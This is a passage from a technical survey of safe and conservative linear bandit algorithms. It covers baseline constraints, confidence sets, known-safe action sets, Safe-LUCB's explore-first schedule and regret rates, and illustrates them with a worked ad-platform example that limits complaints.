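Khezeli and Bitar, like Moradipari and colleagues, apply the baseline to each round separately, so every empty round fails. Moradipari and colleagues are thinking of the individual user or patient, who gains nothing from good results for other people. Khezeli and Bitar show that a learner that respects the per-round version also respects the cumulative one if its failure probabilities over all rounds sum to at most δ. The reverse is false, since the alternating platform respects the cumulative version but not the per-round one.

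A baseline for reward does not limit complaints, so a platform that wants to control both needs a rule for each. In the example, the rounds that beat the baseline have twice the permitted complaints, while those without complaints fall below it.

A baseline rule is also less restrictive than a limit on complaints. The action with the highest reward always earns at least as much as the baseline, so the rule restricts how the learner explores but never which action it can finally choose. A limit on complaints can permanently rule out the highest-earning action, and the best safe action is often right at the limit, where the learner has trouble proving that it is safe. Moradipari and colleagues note this added difficulty. For the baseline problem, they show that their learner needs to use actions close to the baseline only about log T times, compared with a bound of order √T for Khezeli and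 Bitar's algorithm.

Recent papers differ on how much the learner may lose and who may lose it. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) lets the total fall below the required level by up to a fixed reserve. With a reserve of 0.45, the alternating platform would pass even if it began with an empty round. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) is stricter over long runs because it lets the total expected loss against the baseline grow only like log T, whereas a fixed fraction α allows a shortfall proportional to T.

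Cheng also considers the case where the learner doesn't know the baseline's reward. Suppose the data put that reward between 0.4 and 0.6, and α = 0.05. A learner that compares an action's worst case with the baseline's best case will reject even the baseline itself, because 0.4 is less than 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Cheng instead estimates the difference between the two actions directly, so that errors they share cancel out. In one simulated setting with varied past data, this cut the share of rounds in which the learner fell back on the baseline from 88.2% to 19.4%. When the learner also reassessed its earlier rounds using the latest data, the share fell to 0.5%. Rewards were exactly linear in all the simulations, so the results do not show how well the method would work on a real platform.

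The regret added by caution can be moderate. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies learners that only find out which of two items a person prefers. In its main test with linear utilities, the conservative learner had 1.39 times the regret of an unconstrained one. Always playing the baseline gave 3.5 times the regret of the conservative learner. The unconstrained learner broke the baseline rule in all but the loosest setting.

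When several groups share a learner, one group can again do worse than before even if the average does not fall. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies the baseline rule to the average reward of a network of agents. If two agents each used to earn 0.5, an action that gives one 0.9 and the other 0.1 satisfies the rule. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) requires every task to keep up with its own baseline in every round, which would rule that action out.

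### The mean and the measured outcome

All the per-round rules above limit means. Dragazis and Pacchiano limit the outcome itself, noise included. They argue that a limit on the mean is too weak when stronger actions also have less predictable effects, as with a high dose or a fast-moving robot. They require each measured cost to stay below the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. In their dosing model it is enough that

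g(dose) · (aᵀX_t + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ b,

where κ measures the size of the noise before the dose scales it. The term with κ is an extra margin, and it remains even if the learner knows a perfectly.

Suppose the platform shows only the first type of ad, with share x₁, and its measured safety cost is x₁(0.8 + noise), with κ = 0.1. For δ = 0.05, the extra margin is about 0.245, so the condition is 1.045x₁ ≤ 0.4. The platform can fill up to 38% of its slots, compared with 50% under a limit on the mean.

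This rule works well for a battery's temperature, where one high value does damage, but badly for counts of rare events. The platform has 1,000 slots an hour, so its hourly reading is a whole number of complaints per thousand, and only an hour with no complaints reads below 0.4. If complaints arrive independently, about two in three hours have none when the mean safety cost is 0.4. Raising that share to 95% would require cutting the mean to about 0.05, which would reduce the reward from 2/3 to about 0.13. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the realised-cost rule is a limit on the mean with δ in place of b.

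### What "with high probability" promises

If 100 platforms independently ran a learner with hard enforcement and δ = 0.05, we would expect at least 95 of them never to choose an action whose mean cost is over the limit. The guarantee does not cover the others, whose violations can be large or long-lasting. These violations happen because the confidence set does not contain the true a, and the learner can repeat them every round until more data correct the error.

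A 95% safety guarantee for each round separately is much weaker than one for the whole run, because it permits an average of 500 unsafe rounds in 10,000. Khezeli and Bitar define safety round by round but let the failure probability vary, so a designer can make it shrink over time. If it is 0.03/t² in round t, for instance, the probabilities add up to less than 0.05 however long the run lasts, which keeps the chance of any unsafe round below 5%. Kazerouni and colleagues use confidence sets that contain the true parameter in all rounds at once with probability 1 − δ, so their guarantee covers the whole run.

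Neither kind of promise about means does much to restrict a single noisy outcome. Even if the platform plays the best safe action, which keeps the mean within the limit, any hour with a complaint gives a reading of at least 2.5 times the limit.

Dragazis and Pacchiano use one probability for the noise in each outcome and another for errors in the estimate of a. Even with a perfect estimate, a 5% allowance for noise permits about 50 readings above the limit in 1,000 rounds. To keep the chance of even one such reading within 5%, the platform could divide the 5% by 1,000. The share of slots it can give to the first type of ad would then drop from 38% to 32%. The drop is fairly small because the margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

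## Which actions are known to be safe

Under hard enforcement, a learner may play an action only if the learner's data rule out a mean safety cost above *b*. The learner therefore needs an estimate of the constraint vector *a* and a bound on the estimate's error. Hutchinson and colleagues take both from *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011), which developed them for learners with no safety limit.

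### Estimating θ and a

Before round t, the learner has played x_1, …, x_{t−1} and has a reward reading y_s and a safety reading z_s for each. It summarises the actions in a d × d matrix,

V_t = λI + Σ_{s<t} x_s x_sᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant, often 1. For any unit vector u, uᵀV_t u = λ + Σ(uᵀx_s)², so V_t records how much testing the learner has done in each direction. The estimates are

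θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ x_s y_s and â_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ x_s z_s.

The estimate â_t comes from regularised least squares. It is the vector v that minimises Σ(z_s − vᵀx_s)² + λ‖v‖². The penalty λ‖v‖² ensures a unique answer even if the learner has not tested every direction, but it also pulls the estimate towards zero. Suppose a platform gives every slot to one type of ad for four rounds and complaints average 0.8. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4 × 0.8/(4 + 1) = 0.64, which makes the ad look less harmful than it is. The error bound has to allow for this pull towards zero.

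Substituting z_s = aᵀx_s + η_s gives the exact error:

â_t − a = V_t⁻¹ Σ x_s η_s − λV_t⁻¹a.

The sum comes from noise and λV_t⁻¹a comes from the penalty. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues measure the error by the weighted length ‖v‖_V = √(vᵀVv), with V = V_t, which gives more weight to errors in directions that the learner has tested a lot. The penalty's part is then at most √λ S, where S is a known bound on the lengths of a and θ. Adding a bound on the noise gives the radius

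β_t = ρ√(d log((1 + (t−1)/λ)/(δ/2))) + √λ S.

The confidence set for a contains every vector v with ‖v − â_t‖_{V_t} ≤ β_t. It is an ellipsoid centred on â_t, narrow in well-tested directions and wide in the others. The set for θ has the same shape and radius. The probability that a given set misses its true vector in any round is at most δ/2, so both sets contain their true vectors in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.

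### One guarantee for all rounds

A 95% guarantee for each round separately is too weak when the constraint must hold in every round, because the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of rounds. If a statistician recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after each new batch of normally distributed data, the chance that at least one interval misses the true mean is about 19% after ten batches and 37% after a hundred.

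A bandit learner has a further problem, because earlier noise affects which data it collects next. Suppose the platform tests a few ads of the first type, gets few complaints by chance, and so shows more of them. It then relies on its estimate of complaints just when that estimate is too low. Standard formulas for fixed experiments do not cover this case. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list three earlier papers that mistakenly overlooked this dependence, including the news recommendation paper that introduced LinUCB.

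Their proof can be told as a gambling story. Fix a vector u, start with a stake of 1, and in each round multiply the stake by

exp(uᵀx_s η_s/ρ − (uᵀx_s)²/2).

The sub-Gaussian assumption implies that this factor has a mean of at most 1 given the past, however the learner used the past to choose x_s. The game never favours the gambler, so his expected stake is at most 1 whenever he stops, even if he decides when to stop by watching the game. Averaging over u with normally distributed weights gives a combined stake of

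√(det(λI)/det V_t) · exp(‖Σ x_s η_s‖²/(2ρ²)),

where the length is weighted by V_t⁻¹. This stake is large exactly when the noise has pushed the estimate far off.

Now suppose the gambler stops as soon as the combined stake exceeds 2/δ. Since the stake's expected value is at most 1, the probability that he ever stops is at most δ/2. If he never stops, the noise has stayed within its bound in every round. This one probability covers all the rounds, so the designer doesn't need to divide δ among them.

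*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), an earlier version of the work, compares the two approaches for a single repeated action. For an ad that the platform has tested 100 times in 10,000 rounds, with ρ = 1 and δ = 0.05, dividing δ among the rounds bounds the average noise by 0.51. The new method bounds it by 0.34, a third less. The new bound depends on the number of tests, not the number of rounds. Likewise, a tighter version of β_t uses the determinant of V_t instead of the round number, so it does not grow when the platform leaves every slot empty.

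Since all the confidence sets hold at the same time, the learner can also combine them. Once it has shown that an action is safe, it can keep treating that action as safe, even if the latest estimate alone would no longer prove it.

### The known-safe and possibly-safe sets

The learner does not know which vector in the confidence set is a, so it requires vᵀx ≤ b for every v in the set. To find the worst case, write v = â_t + w with ‖w‖_{V_t} ≤ β_t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

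wᵀx ≤ ‖w‖_{V_t} ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹},

and for x ≠ 0 the choice w = β_t V_t⁻¹x/‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} attains the bound. Infinitely many requirements thus reduce to one:

â_tᵀx + β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ b.

The actions in 𝒳 that satisfy this condition form the known-safe set. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) derives the set this way for a convex 𝒳 and notes that a learner can then optimise over it efficiently.

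Changing the sign gives the most favourable case:

â_tᵀx − β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ b.

The actions that satisfy this inequality form the possibly-safe set. An action outside it would break the limit for every plausible a.

The feasible set lies between the two. If the confidence set contains a, then for every action

â_tᵀx − β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ aᵀx ≤ â_tᵀx + β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}.

If an action is known-safe, the right-hand side is at most b, so aᵀx is also at most b. If an action is feasible, aᵀx is at most b, so the left-hand side is also at most b and the action is possibly safe.

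The two-ad example shows the size of the gap. If the estimate is exactly right, with â = (0.8, 0.2), and if β = 1 and V = 100·I, the known-safe condition is 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1‖x‖ ≤ 0.4.

| Set | Best action | Mean reward | True mean safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-safe, V = 100·I | (0.195, 0.805) | 0.598 | 0.317 |
| Known-safe, V = 10,000·I | (0.321, 0.679) | 0.660 | 0.392 |
| Feasible | (0.333, 0.667) | 0.667 | 0.400 |
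| Possibly-safe, V = 10,000·I | (0.346, 0.654) | 0.673 | 0.407 |
| Possibly-safe, V = 100·I | (0.452, 0.548) | 0.726 | 0.471 |

With V = 100·I, the platform must leave 0.083 of the limit unused at its best known-safe action. Each unit of the limit is worth 5/6 of a unit of reward, so the platform loses 0.069 of reward per round even though its estimate is perfect. With a hundred times as much data, it loses about 0.006. In both cases, the best possibly-safe action earns more than the best safe action but breaks the limit.

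The platform can reach V = 100·I using only actions it knows to be safe at the start. If λ = 1 and it knows that a has length at most 1, it can do so by playing (0.4, 0) for 619 rounds and (0, 0.4) for another 619. However, β = 1 is optimistic. With ρ = 0.1, S = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives β ≈ 1.47 after those 1,238 rounds, which lowers the best known-safe reward from 0.598 to about 0.56.

### What one test reveals about other actions

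In those 1,238 rounds the platform never plays the best safe action, (1/3, 2/3). With β = 1, it still knows that action's safety cost to within 0.075. The same vector a determines the safety cost of every action, so the platform can estimate a mixture's safety cost from tests of each type of ad on its own.

If the platform's tests are too similar, it learns much more about some actions than others. Suppose it instead plays (0.3, 0.2) for 1,000 rounds, with λ = β = 1. The error bound on the constraint value is then 0.06 for (0.6, 0.4), which is the same mix at twice the scale, but 0.37 for the best safe action, almost as large as the limit.

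This is because the platform has learned only the sum 0.3a₁ + 0.2a₂, which is 0.28. The vector (0.6, 0.5) gives the same sum as the true (0.8, 0.2), so the data are consistent with both. But if a were (0.6, 0.5), the action (1/3, 2/3) would have a safety cost of 0.53 and exceed the limit. More rounds with the same mix would not rule out either vector.

A learner that mostly plays actions with high rewards can easily collect such lopsided data. The smallest eigenvalue of V_t measures how much the learner has tested its least-tested direction. If this eigenvalue is μ, the error bound for any action x is at most β_t‖x‖/√μ. Amani and colleagues raise the eigenvalue by having the learner play random actions from an initial safe set. They show that after enough random rounds, with high probability, the eigenvalue has grown at least half as fast as expected.

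### The first safe action

In the first round there are no data, so â₁ = 0 and V₁ = λI, and the known-safe condition becomes β₁‖x‖/√λ ≤ b. With the numbers above, β₁ is about 1.27, so the platform could play actions of length up to 0.31. The bound on ‖a‖ alone permits lengths up to 0.4, because it includes no allowance for noise. Hutchinson and colleagues let their learner use an action that passes either test.

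Both tests start from the empty action, whose safety margin is b. If the platform cannot leave slots empty, it needs another starting action x₀ with a known cost c₀ = aᵀx₀ below the limit. For any other action,

aᵀx = c₀ + aᵀ(x − x₀) ≤ c₀ + S_a‖x − x₀‖,

so every available action within a distance of (b − c₀)/S_a from x₀ is safe. In the ad example, let x₀ = (0, 1), with a cost of 0.2, and let S_a = 1. The distance is then 0.2, which lets the platform move about 14% of its slots to the first type of ad. The readings from this new mix tell it how the two complaint rates differ. As the error bound shrinks, it can move more slots.

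If the starting action has no margin, this process cannot begin. Suppose the platform must fill every slot and the limit is 0.2 instead of 0.4. Showing only the second type of ad is now exactly at the limit. The platform is stuck, like one that must give all its slots to a single type of ad. It keeps learning about a₂ but cannot rule out that a₁ is above 0.2, so it cannot give even one slot to the first type.

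Like the work of Pacchiano and colleagues, *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) assumes a starting action strictly below the limit, first for a linear bandit and then for problems with several steps. In the dosing model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, the empty action is a dose of zero. Halving the starting action's margin below the limit halves the largest safe first step and quadruples the number of tests needed for the same precision.

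### When the assumptions are false

If the confidence set does not contain a, the known-safe set may include unsafe actions. The learner is also likely to choose them, because it seeks the highest reward, and in the ad example doing so pushes it towards the limit.

**The noise is larger than assumed.** Suppose the platform sets ρ = 0.1 but the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3. After the 1,238 rounds above, the part of β that allows for noise is about 0.47, and the actual noise exceeds it about 30% of the time. The confidence set will usually still contain a, because the formula allows 1 for the pull towards zero, which is actually only 0.08. The platform cannot count on this extra margin, which depends on the numbers in this example. Errors in the same direction are worse. If people complain less during a holiday month, the confidence set closes in on a vector that is too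 low for the rest of the year.

**If the length of a is larger than assumed,** the platform can violate the constraint in the first round. Suppose it believes that the length is at most 0.5 when it is really 0.82. It then treats any action of length up to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 as safe, and may give 80% of its slots to the first type of ad. The true cost is 0.64, which is above the limit of 0.4.

A bound that is certain to be true may be too loose to be useful. With complaints counted per thousand slots, the platform knows for certain only that neither rate exceeds 1,000, so the length of a is at most about 1,414. This limits the first test to 0.0003 of the slots, which is less than one slot in an hour that has 1,000 slots. In practice, the platform would have to base its bound on past campaigns, so the safety guarantee would depend on how similar the new ads are to the old ones.

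The best evidence on what happens in practice comes from SafeOpt, an algorithm that applies similar reasoning to nonlinear functions. It needs a bound on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness, instead of a bound on the length of a. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of replaced the proven radius with a rule of thumb. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that the radius was usually set to a constant such as 2. In their simulations, such shortcuts could produce significant errors in the bounds even in fairly easy settings, and a norm bound that was too low led to significant safety violations. A version with a valid radius stayed safe and still performed well.

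Setting the norm bound too high also causes problems, because it makes the learner too cautious to explore, as *PACSBO* (2024) notes. That paper estimates the norm from data instead, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for a method of this kind. Fiedler and colleagues prefer to rely on bounded noise and a known limit on how steep the function is. Engineers can often supply such a limit, but it would not help the ad platform, because the steepest slope of aᵀx is the length of a, which the platform does not know.

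**The safety cost is not linear.** The safety guarantee can then fail. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) explains that SafeOpt has a similar weakness, since its guarantee requires the true constraint to belong to the assumed family of functions. If the true mean cost differs from aᵀx by at most a known ε for every action, a wider margin restores safety. Adding ε√(t−1) to β_t covers the misfit's effect on the estimate, and adding a further ε to the margin covers the misfit at the action itself.

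Unlike the allowance for noise, this margin does not shrink with more data. With ε = 0.02 and the same alternating tests, the extra margin at (1/3, 2/3) is about 0.07 both after 1,238 rounds and after a hundred times as many. The platform would permanently be unable to use nearly a fifth of its limit.

Even with a false model, the learner stays safe as long as its upper estimate of the cost of each action it plays is at least the true cost. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes this point about learned models of physical systems, where safety is possible even if the true system lies outside the model's uncertainty set.

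## Why ordinary optimism fails, and exploring first as a remedy

If a learner always plays the action in the known-safe set with the highest optimistic reward estimate, then with high probability it respects the limit in every round. But it can get stuck on a mediocre action and lose a fixed amount of reward per round, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

### The step that breaks

In an ordinary linear bandit, an optimistic learner searches over all actions in 𝒳 and all vectors in the confidence set for θ. It picks the action x_t and the vector θ̃_t that give the highest value θ̃_tᵀx_t. If the confidence set contains the true θ, the learner could also have picked the best action x* together with θ. It preferred another pair, so

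θ̃_tᵀx_t ≥ θᵀx*.

The round's regret is therefore at most θ̃_tᵀx_t − θᵀx_t, the amount by which the learner overestimates the reward of the action it plays. Both vectors lie in the confidence set, so this is at most 2β_t‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}. The regret can be large only when the learner is uncertain about that action's reward, and in that case playing the action gives it a lot of information.

We can make this precise using the determinant of V_t. Playing x_t multiplies it by 1 + ‖x_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}, and after T rounds it is at most (λ + T/d)^d. With λ = 1, the squared uncertainties ‖x_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹} therefore sum to at most about 2d log T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties themselves sum to at most about √(2dT log T). Since β_T grows like √(d log T), total regret is Õ(d√T).

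Under a safety limit, the learner searches only the known-safe set, which may not contain x*. It could not have picked x*, so the inequality θ̃_tᵀx_t ≥ θᵀx* no longer follows. Amani and colleagues split the regret of a round accordingly:

θᵀx* − θᵀx_t = (θ̃_tᵀx_t − θᵀx_t) + (θᵀx* − θ̃_tᵀx_t).

The difference θ̃_tᵀx_t − θᵀx_t is the estimation error, and the usual optimism argument still bounds its total over T rounds by Õ(d√T). Amani and colleagues call the other term, θᵀx* − θ̃_tᵀx_t, the "regret of safety". This term is never positive in the unconstrained problem, but under a safety constraint it is positive whenever the true reward of x* exceeds the highest optimistic estimate in the known-safe set.

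### How a learner gets stuck

Suppose the platform in the two-ad example has shown only the first type of ad. It knows almost exactly the reward (1) and safety cost (0.8, twice the limit of 0.4) of filling every slot with that type. It plays (1/2, 0), which earns 1/2. The best safe action, (1/3, 2/3), earns 2/3, but reaching it requires showing the second type.

The platform has no data on the second type, so with λ = 1 it estimates both rates as 0, give or take β (taking the same β for rewards and complaints). It may hope for a reward of β per unit of share, but for safety it must also allow for a complaint rate of β. To make room for those complaints, it would have to withdraw β/0.8 = 1.25β of the first type, giving up 1.25β of certain reward for a hoped-for gain of β. The platform therefore keeps playing (1/2, 0), gets no data on the second type, and faces the same choice in the next round.

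The platform loses 1/6 per round this way, or about 167,000 over a million rounds. Almost all of that is regret of safety, because the platform's error in estimating the reward of (1/2, 0) is close to zero. Without the limit, it would have tried the second type straight away, because the radius β is at least the length of θ, 1.12, so its optimistic estimate of the second type's reward exceeds the 1 that the first type earns.

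### Safe-LUCB

Amani and colleagues' remedy is to make the learner collect varied data before it starts to optimise. Their two-phase algorithm, Safe-LUCB, is named after LUCB (linear upper confidence bound), the ordinary optimistic method.

For the first T′ rounds, the learner draws actions at random from a set it knows to be safe before it has any data. Given the known matrix B and a known bound S on the length of θ, this set contains every action with ‖Bx‖ ≤ b/S. During this phase, the learner ignores rewards when choosing actions and tests all directions.

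In each round from T′ + 1 on, the algorithm computes the confidence set and the known-safe set from all its data so far, then plays the optimistic choice within the known-safe set. The known-safe set can still expand as new data comes in.

The first phase plays random actions to raise the smallest eigenvalue of V_t. Actions in the second phase depend on earlier results, so it is hard to prove that they cover every direction. But later data can never reduce the eigenvalue, so the increase from the first phase lasts for the whole run.

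### How long to explore

Amani and colleagues bound the regret of safety by finding a known-safe action close to x*. They shrink x* towards the origin until it passes the safety test. The steps below use a separate constraint vector a, as in the ad example. Their formulation uses the uncertainty of Bx* instead of x*, which adds a factor of ‖B‖.

If the confidence set contains a, the learner's upper estimate of the cost of x* is at most

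aᵀx* + 2β_t‖x*‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ b + 2β_t‖x*‖_{V_t⁻¹}.

Scaling an action by α scales this upper estimate by α too. The action αx* is therefore known-safe for

α = b/(b + 2β_t‖x*‖_{V_t⁻¹}).

The learner could have picked αx*, so the optimistic value of its actual choice is at least αθᵀx*. If mean rewards are at most 1, the regret of safety is then at most

1 − α ≤ (2β_t/b)‖x*‖_{V_t⁻¹}.

After T′ random rounds the smallest eigenvalue of V_t has grown in proportion to T′, so ‖x*‖_{V_t⁻¹} is at most of order 1/√T′. Over the remaining rounds, the regret of safety adds up to order T/√T′. The random phase itself costs up to a constant per round, which gives order T′. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner has to minimise

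T′ + T/√T′.

The derivative is zero at T′ = (T/2)^(2/3), so both terms are of order T^(2/3). The estimation error adds only Õ(√T), and Safe-LUCB's total regret is Õ(T^(2/3)). For T = 1,000,000 the trade-off looks like this:

| Random rounds T′ | T/√T′ | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 32,623 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,162 | 103,162 |

Exploring first has regret of order T^(2/3), compared with √T for an ordinary linear bandit. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000. The gap widens with time, since a hundred times as many rounds multiply T^(2/3) by about 22 but √T by only 10. Still, the average loss per round from exploring first goes to zero, which plain optimism inside the known-safe set cannot guarantee.

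The constants can make the first phase long. Suppose the platform knows that a has length at most 1, and that ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. In the first phase it plays (0.4, 0) or (0, 0.4) with equal probability. For a run of a million rounds, the version of Amani and colleagues' formula for separate readings then sets T′ at about 46,000. The platform earns 0.3 per round on average during this phase, so it loses about 17,000 in reward compared with playing x*. Afterwards, if its estimates are accurate, its best known-safe action earns only about 0.017 less per round than x*, instead of 1/6 less every round.

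The argument also requires that the learner can play αx*. Suppose the platform could choose only between (0, 1) and (1/3, 2/3). Because (1/3, 2/3) lies exactly on the limit, it fails the test whenever the estimate is accurate and the allowance for error is positive, however much the learner explores. When Amani and colleagues extend Safe-LUCB to a finite list of actions that changes each round, they therefore assume that the best safe action stays strictly below the limit.

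### When the best safe action has room to spare

Let Δ = b − aᵀx* be the safety margin at the best safe action. If Δ is positive, x* passes the safety test as soon as 2β_t‖x*‖_{V_t⁻¹} ≤ Δ. From then on the learner could pick x*, so the inequality from the ordinary proof holds again and the regret of safety is never positive.

The random phase only has to last until then. Let σ² be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the random actions. A phase of about

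T′ = 8β_T²/(σ²Δ²)

rounds is enough. Since β_T² grows only like log T, so does T′, and total regret falls to Õ(√T). Amani and colleagues note that T′ need not grow with T at all if the learner never removes an action from the known-safe set once it has proved it safe.

The learner must know Δ, or a positive lower bound on it, to tell when it may stop exploring. A small margin also makes the exploration phase very long. If the platform's limit were 0.9 instead of 0.4, the best safe action would be to show only the first type of ad, at a cost of 0.8 and with a margin of 0.1. With the numbers above, the phase would take about 5,000 rounds out of a million. With a limit of 0.81, the margin would be 0.01 and the phase would take more than 600,000 rounds. The platform would then do better to ignore the margin and use the T^(2/3) schedule.

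A more basic restriction is that, at least when the action set 𝒳 is convex, a positive margin means no action in 𝒳, safe or unsafe, has a higher reward than x*. If one did, the learner could move a small step from x* towards it, which would raise the reward and use only part of the margin, so x* would not be the best safe action. The Õ(√T) bound therefore covers platforms whose limit does not lower the best reward they can get, but not the original ad example, where x* lies on the limit and Δ = 0.

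Even so, work on safe bandits with Gaussian processes, which model nonlinear responses, typically assumes that the constraint is not tight at the best action, as Hutchinson and colleagues observe.

In an appendix to their work on baselines, Moradipari and colleagues replace the fixed first phase with a check in every round. If the smallest eigenvalue of V_t is below a threshold of order β_t²/Δ², the learner plays a small random action. Otherwise it plays an optimistic action. They prove the same Õ(√T) bound, again for a known positive margin, and explicitly exclude the case Δ = 0.

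### Estimating the margin, and two simulations

A learner that does not know Δ can use the T^(2/3) schedule, but it may then explore for far longer than necessary. GSLUCB (generalized safe linear upper confidence bound), also by Amani and colleagues, starts with this schedule. After each round of the random phase, it finds the best safe action under each parameter vector consistent with the data, and uses the smallest margin among these actions as a lower bound on Δ. If the bound is positive, GSLUCB converts it into a phase length with the formula above, and stops exploring once it has completed that many rounds.

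Finding the smallest margin is hard in general, and Amani and colleagues do it only for a finite list of actions. They tested GSLUCB on lists of 15 actions in four dimensions, all with a positive margin, and averaged the results over 20 random problems. GSLUCB did much better than Safe-LUCB on the long schedule and came close to a version of Safe-LUCB that was given Δ. They give no separate regret analysis for GSLUCB, so the simulation is the only evidence for this gain. In the worst case GSLUCB does no better than the long schedule, and for the ad platform, where Δ = 0, stopping early would never be justified.

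Their other simulation compares Safe-LUCB with a version that skips the random phase, over 100,000 rounds. Each action is a point with both coordinates between −1 and 1. In the notation used here, θ = (−0.9, −0.044), a is about (0.62, 1.64) and b = 0.9. The best safe action is the corner (−1, −1), which earns 0.944.

| | With random phase | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Random rounds | 1,054 | 0 |
| x* known-safe when optimism starts | yes | no |
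| x* known-safe after 50,000 rounds | yes | no |

The version without the random phase had much higher regret. It could not prove x* safe in 50,000 rounds, even though x* is far from the limit, with a cost of about −2.26 and a margin of 3.16.

Judging by the numbers, this learner seems to have fallen into the same trap as the ad platform. Before it has any data, the longest steps it knows to be safe point roughly along (−1, 1) or the opposite way, nearly at right angles to x*. The best safe action along (−1, 1) has a reward of about 0.76, which is high enough to keep an optimistic learner there, and testing that direction provides almost no information about (−1, −1). A thousand random rounds were enough to prevent this. But this is a single two-dimensional problem with a very generous margin, so it provides little evidence of how Safe-LUCB performs when x* lies on the limit.

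### Is T^(2/3) the right rate?

Exploring first also works when the objective changes over time. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2022) studies a learner that faces a new convex cost function in every round and sees its gradient only after acting. The safety constraints are linear and fixed, and the learner gets noisy measurements of its safety costs. Its performance is compared with that of the best single safe action in hindsight.

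Chaudhary and Kalathil's algorithm, safe online projected gradient descent, starts from a known safe action and adds small random changes for T^(2/3) rounds. It then computes a set of actions known to be safe and keeps that set fixed. In each later round, it takes a step that would have reduced the latest cost and, if the step leads out of the set, moves to the nearest point inside. Regret is O(T^(2/3)) up to logarithmic factors, and with high probability there are no violations. Chaudhary and Kalathil point out that assuming a known margin at the best action is not meaningful here because the cost functions vary arbitrarily. They leave open whether a better rate is possible.

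*Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) achieves Õ(√T) regret without violations under the same assumptions, so the slower rate was a weakness of the explore-first method. Safe linear bandits with safety readings don't need a separate exploration phase either. Safe-LTS, the Thompson sampling algorithm of Moradipari and colleagues, has regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors without one.

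Amani and colleagues' formulation, in which the learner never observes the safety cost, may be harder. A contrived version of the ad example shows why. Suppose the complaint rate of the first type of ad equals the click rate of the second, so that a = (θ₂, 0). Let θ = (1, 0.5) and b = 0.5. The best safe action is to show only the first type, which puts the complaint rate exactly at the limit. Doing so reveals only θ₁, but whether it is safe depends on θ₂. To learn θ₂, the platform has to show the second type, which earns 0.5 less per round.

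After n such rounds, the platform can estimate θ₂ to within roughly 1/√n. It must then move about 2/√n of its slots from the first type to the second, which loses about 1/√n per round. The total loss is about n/2 + T/√n, which is again smallest when n is of order T^(2/3). The few slots that go to the second type later add too little data to change this. If the platform could count complaints, every round near (1, 0) would directly improve its estimate of a₁. The loss in round t would then shrink like 1/√t, for a total of order √T.

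This heuristic does not prove that every algorithm must do this badly, but it resembles a known pattern in partial monitoring, a family of problems where the learner may not observe its own reward. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) shows that regret is of order T^(2/3) in the worst case if the learner may have to incur constant regret per round to gain information. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, for games of this type. Neither result includes an unknown safety limit, so neither settles the question for safe bandits.

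Amani and colleagues left open whether anyone could improve their T^(2/3) bound. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* lists the problem as future work, and its √T method applies here only in special cases. When B is the identity matrix, the reward reading also reveals the safety cost, so the difficulty in the contrived example disappears. For a general B, nobody appears to have published a better bound or a proof that T^(2/3) is optimal.

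## Larger exploration bonuses and random sampling

If a learner can measure the constraint value after each action, it doesn't need a separate exploration phase. In every round it chooses from the actions it knows are safe, but gives those with uncertain rewards a larger bonus than an ordinary optimistic learner would. This reduces regret to Õ(d√T), the usual rate for linear bandits without a safety limit. A learner can also reach a √T rate by adding random noise to its reward estimate, which makes each choice easier to compute but gives a weaker guarantee when d is large.

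### How large the bonus has to be

An ordinary optimistic learner ranks actions by θ̂_tᵀx + β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}, which is the estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. Hutchinson and colleagues describe a family of safe algorithms that multiply this bonus by a constant κ. In each round, the learner plays the action in the known-safe set that maximises

θ̂_tᵀx + κβ_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}.

The safety test stays the same, so the learner is as cautious as before. Only its ranking of the known-safe actions changes.

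We can find a sufficient κ by shrinking x*, as in the analysis of Safe-LUCB. Write w = ‖x*‖_{V_t⁻¹} for the uncertainty at the best safe action. If the confidence set contains a, then for

α = 1/(1 + (2/b)β_t w)

the shrunken action αx* is in the known-safe set.

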